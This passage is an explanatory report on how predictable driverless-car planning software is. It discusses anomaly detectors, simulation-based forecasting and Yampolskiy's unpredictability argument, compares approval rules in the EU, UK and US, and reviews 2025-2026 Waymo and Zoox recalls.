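Stocco and others tested this approach in a driving simulator in 2020. Their detector, SelfOracle, predicted 77 per cent of the driving failures that occurred in unusual conditions, up to six seconds ahead. Other detectors estimate how probable an image is, but this can fail badly. In 2019 Nalisnick and others found that networks trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to more pictures of animals and vehicles. Newer detectors may do better, but these results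 show that networks don't always rate unfamiliar images as unusual.

A planner that generates many trajectories can also use their spread as a warning. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a planner and notes that some of the spread reflects uncertainty in the environment that more training data wouldn't remove. The spread might raise an alarm even at a familiar traffic island, because half the trajectories go left and half go right. In a strange scene, the trajectories might all agree and all be wrong, so the spread would give no warning.

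False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 77 per cent of these but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of familiar ones. In a million scenes it would find 77 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The main limit is that developers can't be sure how many new situations remain, though they can add each one they find to the training data. An alarm can still make the vehicle easier to predict if it always triggers the same response, such as slowing down. Engineers then know what the vehicle will do after an alarm, even though they can't say what the learned policy would have done.

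### Running a copy of the policy

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites two arguments that complex software might be impossible to predict, even with full access to it. Rice's theorem states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as ever producing a certain output. Computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them.

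The amount of computing required is a bigger barrier to predicting a planner's decisions than Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns all programs, including those that never finish, while a planner has to finish within a fraction of a second. An engineer can find out what a planner does with an image by running it on that image. In theory, the engineer could try every image, because a digital camera can produce only a finite number of them. But with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, that number is $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is far too many to test. Proofs about large networks also require too much computing.

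Computational irreducibility is more relevant, because there may be no quicker way to get a large network's exact output than to run it. But an engineer with a copy of the network can get that output by running the copy, provided that its arithmetic, random seed and message timing match the vehicle's.

An engineer who forecasts decisions by running a copy of the policy has to simulate its sensor data, which requires guessing what other people will do. Each plan depends on the situation that the previous plan produced, so the copy has to calculate them one at a time. A three-second forecast at ten plans a second requires 30 plans. If each takes a tenth of a second, the forecast is ready after three seconds, which is too late. A computer ten times as fast would finish in 0.3 seconds and leave 2.7 seconds to use the forecast. Engineers don't face this deadline before deployment, so they can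 run as many copies as they can afford.

The repeated runs in CARLA already showed that simulators themselves add randomness. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and others in which a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test might pass on one run and fail on the next. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) combines several simulators and prioritizes results on which they agree. Agreement is reassuring, but the simulators may all rely on the same wrong assumptions about people.

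An engineer can deal with much of this by running many simulations with different pedestrians, random seeds and sensor noise. If the vehicle stops before the crosswalk in 96 of 100 runs, she can estimate the probability of a stop at about 96 per cent, as long as the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. She doesn't need a faster way to work out the network's output than running it.

### More capable agents

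Yampolskiy also argues that people can't foresee the specific actions of an agent smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He presents this as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system. That contradicts the definition, so such prediction must be impossible.

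This conclusion is about superintelligence, and a driving policy can be excellent at driving without being smarter than people in general. But Yampolskiy also gives examples of narrower systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew it would try to win but couldn't predict its every move. A driving policy could also find a gap in traffic that no engineer would have considered.

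The proof has a gap even when applied to a superintelligence, because a person who can reproduce a machine's decisions by running a copy of it isn't necessarily as intelligent as the machine. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and enough time could predict all its moves without becoming a better chess player. The proof is more convincing when the person has no copy, but it still rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

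Greater skill can make some actions easier to predict. A novice driver approaching a stopped truck might brake, swerve or fail to notice it, while an expert will almost certainly slow down in time. Skill makes an agent harder to predict when there are many good options, or when the best one depends on something the observer can't see.

Outcomes can also be predictable when actions are not. Someone playing against a much stronger chess computer can't predict its next move but can be confident of losing. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes with unpredictable details can be predicted at a coarser level of description. Whether a vehicle will stop can likewise be easier to predict than its exact trajectory.

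But even if the vehicle will reach its destination without hitting anyone, a pedestrian still needs to be able to tell whether to cross. The chess comparison is also misleading, because a chess computer can gain from surprising its opponent, while a driverless vehicle usually gains nothing from surprising a pedestrian. When several trajectories are about equally safe and fast, developers can have the planner choose the one that people find easiest to predict.

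## Approval before deployment, and what fleets then did

Regulators must decide whether to allow a driverless fleet before anyone knows exactly what its vehicles will meet on the road. They can demand evidence beforehand, or they can let the company start and intervene when something goes wrong. Most do some of each. Waymo and Zoox recalled their driving software several times in 2025 and 2026, and their filings describe behaviour that the companies had not caught before deployment.

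### What companies must show beforehand

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its operational design domain. Supporting claims might be that it detects people at the kerb from 40 metres away, that it yields to them, and that it can still stop if a sensor fails. Each claim is backed by test results, simulations and engineering analyses. A reviewer can challenge any step, for example by asking whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. A safety case is a kind of explanation given in advance, but it covers a class of situations and does not explain any single manoeuvre.

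The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles and robotaxis that serve a set area. An authority must approve the design before the vehicles go into service. The manufacturer must show how the system handles ordinary traffic, critical situations, failures and the limits of its domain, and the authority audits this evidence and tests the vehicle. The 2022 text gives an indicative acceptable risk of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is 100 times higher than the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used. Even to demonstrate this higher rate by driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, so much of the evidence must come from analysis and simulation.

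The UN regulation described earlier, which isn't in force yet, takes a similar approach. It makes the safety case a central requirement and adds audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in service.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. "Legally" here means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so an authorised vehicle may occasionally break a rule. The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves most details of the required evidence to later regulations. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

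California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for particular places and conditions, known as the operational design domain. Applicants must certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law within that domain, and in 2025 the DMV proposed revised rules that would also require a safety case. A filing by Waymo includes a map of the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), that domain covered the entire San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. The map shows residents where the vehicles may drive, but doesn't help them predict what a vehicle will do at a particular crosswalk.

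The US federal government doesn't approve driving software in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it relies on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and investigates possible defects afterwards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Those standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights. According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, NHTSA aims to finish broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends.

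| Rules | Standard for driving, set in advance | Safety case | After an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Obey traffic law and handle a range of scenarios | Similar evidence, which the authority audits | Manufacturer's reports and recorded data |
| UN regulation, pending | Drive safely and obey traffic law | Yes | Monitoring and reports |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Travel safely and legally | Left to later regulations | Compulsory disclosure and official investigations |
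| California | Obey traffic law within the approved domain | In the 2025 proposal | Recorded data, citations and permit restrictions |
| US federal practice | None specific to driving decisions | No | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

All of these rules except the federal ones set some standard for behaviour, but none requires a vehicle to give a reason before it acts, or a company to measure how well people can forecast what its vehicles will do. A regulator could ask for such a measurement before approval, using forecasting tests like those described earlier.

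The incidents below all happened in the United States, so they don't show how well the European or UN procedures work. A safety case could have prevented one of these incidents only if the people who wrote it had thought of the situation and tested how the vehicle responded.

### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early. In its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gives an unusually specific cause.

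Waymo had long designed its vehicles to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and started moving. Waymo then updated the software so that staying stopped took precedence over getting out of the way.

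Waymo could have foreseen the situation, since its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Predicting how the vehicles would respond was harder. Stopping for a school bus and not blocking one are both sensible rules, and someone who knew both would also have needed to know which took priority and what the new prediction method would output. But engineers could have replayed recorded bus stops with the old and new software, and they would probably have seen the change before the new software was used near children.

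Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 8 km/h and then passed a bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had the update by 17 November. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

Its explanation may not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the Atlanta school district counted six incidents between May and November. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation, the car approached from a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, which also looked different from a car waiting behind a bus and then moving too soon.

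The update didn't end the violations. Waymo said the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. But Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district kept recording violations after the December recall and had documented 23 by late January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which may mean that later updates fixed the problem.

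Both claims could be true, since a fleet might pass school buses illegally on a regular basis but still less often than human drivers do. Without waiting for the statistics, Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop. Austin's district asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when children travel to and from school.

### Flooded roads

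On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo acknowledges in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a flood sweeping an unoccupied Waymo into a creek.

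The fault was in how the vehicle responded to the water, so an engineer who saw the flood in the perception output could reasonably have forecast a stop and been wrong. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads. It doesn't explain why the software did this, so nobody outside the company can tell whether other hazards might produce the same response.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how the vehicles made driving decisions. NHTSA accepted the report but told Waymo to amend it once the company had a final remedy to describe.

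Restricting the domain can make a fleet more predictable even if nobody understands its policy any better. An engineer who doesn't know what a vehicle will do in a flood can still predict that it will be kept away from floods, but that prediction depends on forecasts of where the water will be, which can also fail. SFist (2026) reports that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and vehicles driving into flooded areas. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), published later by the same local news site, summarises a CNN investigation that included a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo entered floodwater.

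### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, and the problem returned each time the company thought it had dealt with it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two sets of incidents. In April, six vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes that were under construction.

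In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a drive that month. He could see construction signs, lights and police ahead, but the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. What Slade saw was enough to predict how a human driver would react, but it misled him about the Waymo.

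In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo says that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. If the software recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, engineers could have found the mistake by reading or testing its priorities. But a vehicle that didn't recognise the zone would have driven in even with perfect priorities. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 13 entries came from each fault.

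Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their recognition and priorities. It also made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and gave its remote staff more ability to help. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in less than six weeks, compared with 13 in April and May. The June update hadn't solved the problem, and the two counts don't show whether it helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo hasn't given its freeway mileage for either period.

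On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three vehicles that entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass a police traffic break in San Francisco. The DMV said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in the rest of the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy.

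To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. This requirement is close to a demand for predictable behaviour, but it came only after a year of freeway service. A convincing demonstration would have to include closures unlike those Waymo used to develop the fix, because the company had already corrected the software after problems in Phoenix and again after problems in the Bay Area.

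Traffic breaks are harder to foresee than freeway construction, which is common. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that workers can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because he could guess what they wanted. He argues that driving is a social activity and that no set of rules covers every improvised signal. Even if he is right, a company planning to drive on California's freeways could have tested for traffic breaks, because the California Highway Patrol uses them routinely.

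### Officers directing traffic

Waymo's other recall in November concerned intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. As AutoSpies describes the filing, on 8 May an officer signalled a vehicle to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the vehicle moved forward and hit a car that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

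The vehicle's correct first response would have made its second harder to predict. Anyone who saw it obey the officer would have expected it to keep waiting, because people know that an instruction to stop still applies when a truck blocks their view of the officer. Engineers would have found the fault in a test only if they had hidden the officer after the vehicle stopped and kept watching.

A crash report to NHTSA (2026) may describe the same event, though it doesn't mention the recall. One morning in May, a Waymo in Austin stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, started moving again after the crossing traffic had cleared, and collided with a passenger car. The report lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h) and no injuries.

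Waymo began updating its vehicles in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. The recall became public two weeks later. Until then, passengers and police officers had no official notice that a Waymo might stop following an instruction once it could no longer detect the person who had given it. It's too soon to say whether the fix has held.

### Smoke and unnecessary lane crossings

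Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless robotaxis on public roads in July 2026. On 20 June, an empty vehicle had encountered heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards, and the firefighters put out traffic cones. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

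Zoox's software could already detect heavy smoke to some extent, so the company had at least partly foreseen the situation. Zoox says the software may fail to detect and respond to smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, but it gives no deeper cause. The absence of cones probably mattered, because cones would have given the software a second cue to stop the vehicle. A firefighter would have found the vehicle's behavior hard to predict at any point. It would have seemed not to detect the smoke when it drove in, and to detect something when it braked and swerved a moment later, but neither action would have shown what it would do next.

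The company released an update on 15 July and reported that it had found no similar event in its records. With only 105 vehicles, Zoox may not encounter another hidden fire scene for a long time, so a few months without an incident would be little evidence that the fix works. Emergency scenes in general, however, are a growing concern as fleets spread to more cities, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

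Some of the surprises came in ordinary conditions. In December 2025 Zoox recalled its software because vehicles crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). A driver in the next lane would have had no smoke or flood to warn her that the robotaxi might behave oddly.

### Test drivers and unexplained braking

Some test drivers suffered whiplash and sprains in 2024 and 2025 when their vehicles braked or moved suddenly, according to workplace injury records obtained by the news site TechCrunch. Test drivers ought to be unusually good at predicting these vehicles, because they spend their working days in them, watch the same road as the software and know that it makes mistakes.

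BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises the records. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, most from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after a vehicle braked for no known reason. At least two other incidents also involved braking for no clear reason. Zoox's drivers described repeated sudden stops, some for debris that didn't exist and others when an internal problem shut the driving system down completely.

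These stops differ from the recalls because there may have been no warning sign outside the vehicle. If the software brakes for an object that isn't there, a driver watching the road has no cue. Someone with a live view of the detected objects might get a moment's warning of phantom debris, though probably not of a system shutdown. The driver of a car behind has even less information, which is one way unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end crash.

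Neither company gave a cause for the individual events or announced a specific fix. Waymo said safety was its priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its vehicles had driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the distance driven. Employers have to report only some injuries, so the records are too incomplete to calculate a reliable rate. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites sources inside Zoox who said injuries there continued in 2026, and researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that autonomous vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless roadside objects. In simulation, Bulat and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity to the type of roadside object.

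### Fewer crashes, but still surprising

Despite these incidents, the available comparisons suggest that Waymo's vehicles crash much less often than human drivers do. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, found about 65 per cent fewer crashes in 2025. Waymo itself claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

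These numbers don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. A fleet that mostly avoids fast collisions could reduce serious injuries far more than minor scrapes. Waymo chooses the human benchmark for its own figures, which is a reason to prefer the insurers' estimate where the two measure the same thing. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers.

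The result doesn't extend to every company. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to Engadget.

The number of crashes can also grow while the crash rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. If a fleet drives six times as far and halves its crash rate, it has three times as many crashes. The number of surprises can grow in the same way. NHTSA estimated in late 2025 that Waymo's vehicles covered two million miles a week, so a mistake they made once in a million miles would happen about twice a week. When NHTSA had seen only one report of a Waymo passing a school bus, it judged from the mileage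 that earlier incidents were likely.

Most of the surprising behaviour in these cases doesn't appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect or from the closed-lane incidents that autumn. If its vehicles drove into construction zones every week without hitting anything, their crash rate wouldn't rise, but workers behind the cones would still be in danger because they rely on traffic staying out.

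A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 raises a question about predictability even though the vehicle reacted well. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at 14 mph. If the model is right, the vehicle's reaction made the collision much less severe. But the comparison begins when the child appears, so it doesn't show whether the vehicle should already have been going more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools at such times.

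Waymo's vehicles are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake at the same time, because they share software. A faulty release can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas one person misreading a row of cones does not make drivers elsewhere more likely to do so. Five vehicles entered construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Simple statistical limits on rare failures assume that the failures are independent, which these were not, and such clusters can occur even when the average rate is low.

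But shared software also makes a mistake easier to predict once someone has seen it. An engineer who learned on 18 May that one Waymo had driven between the cones would have had good reason to expect others to do the same, and could have kept them off that stretch of freeway while she looked for the cause.
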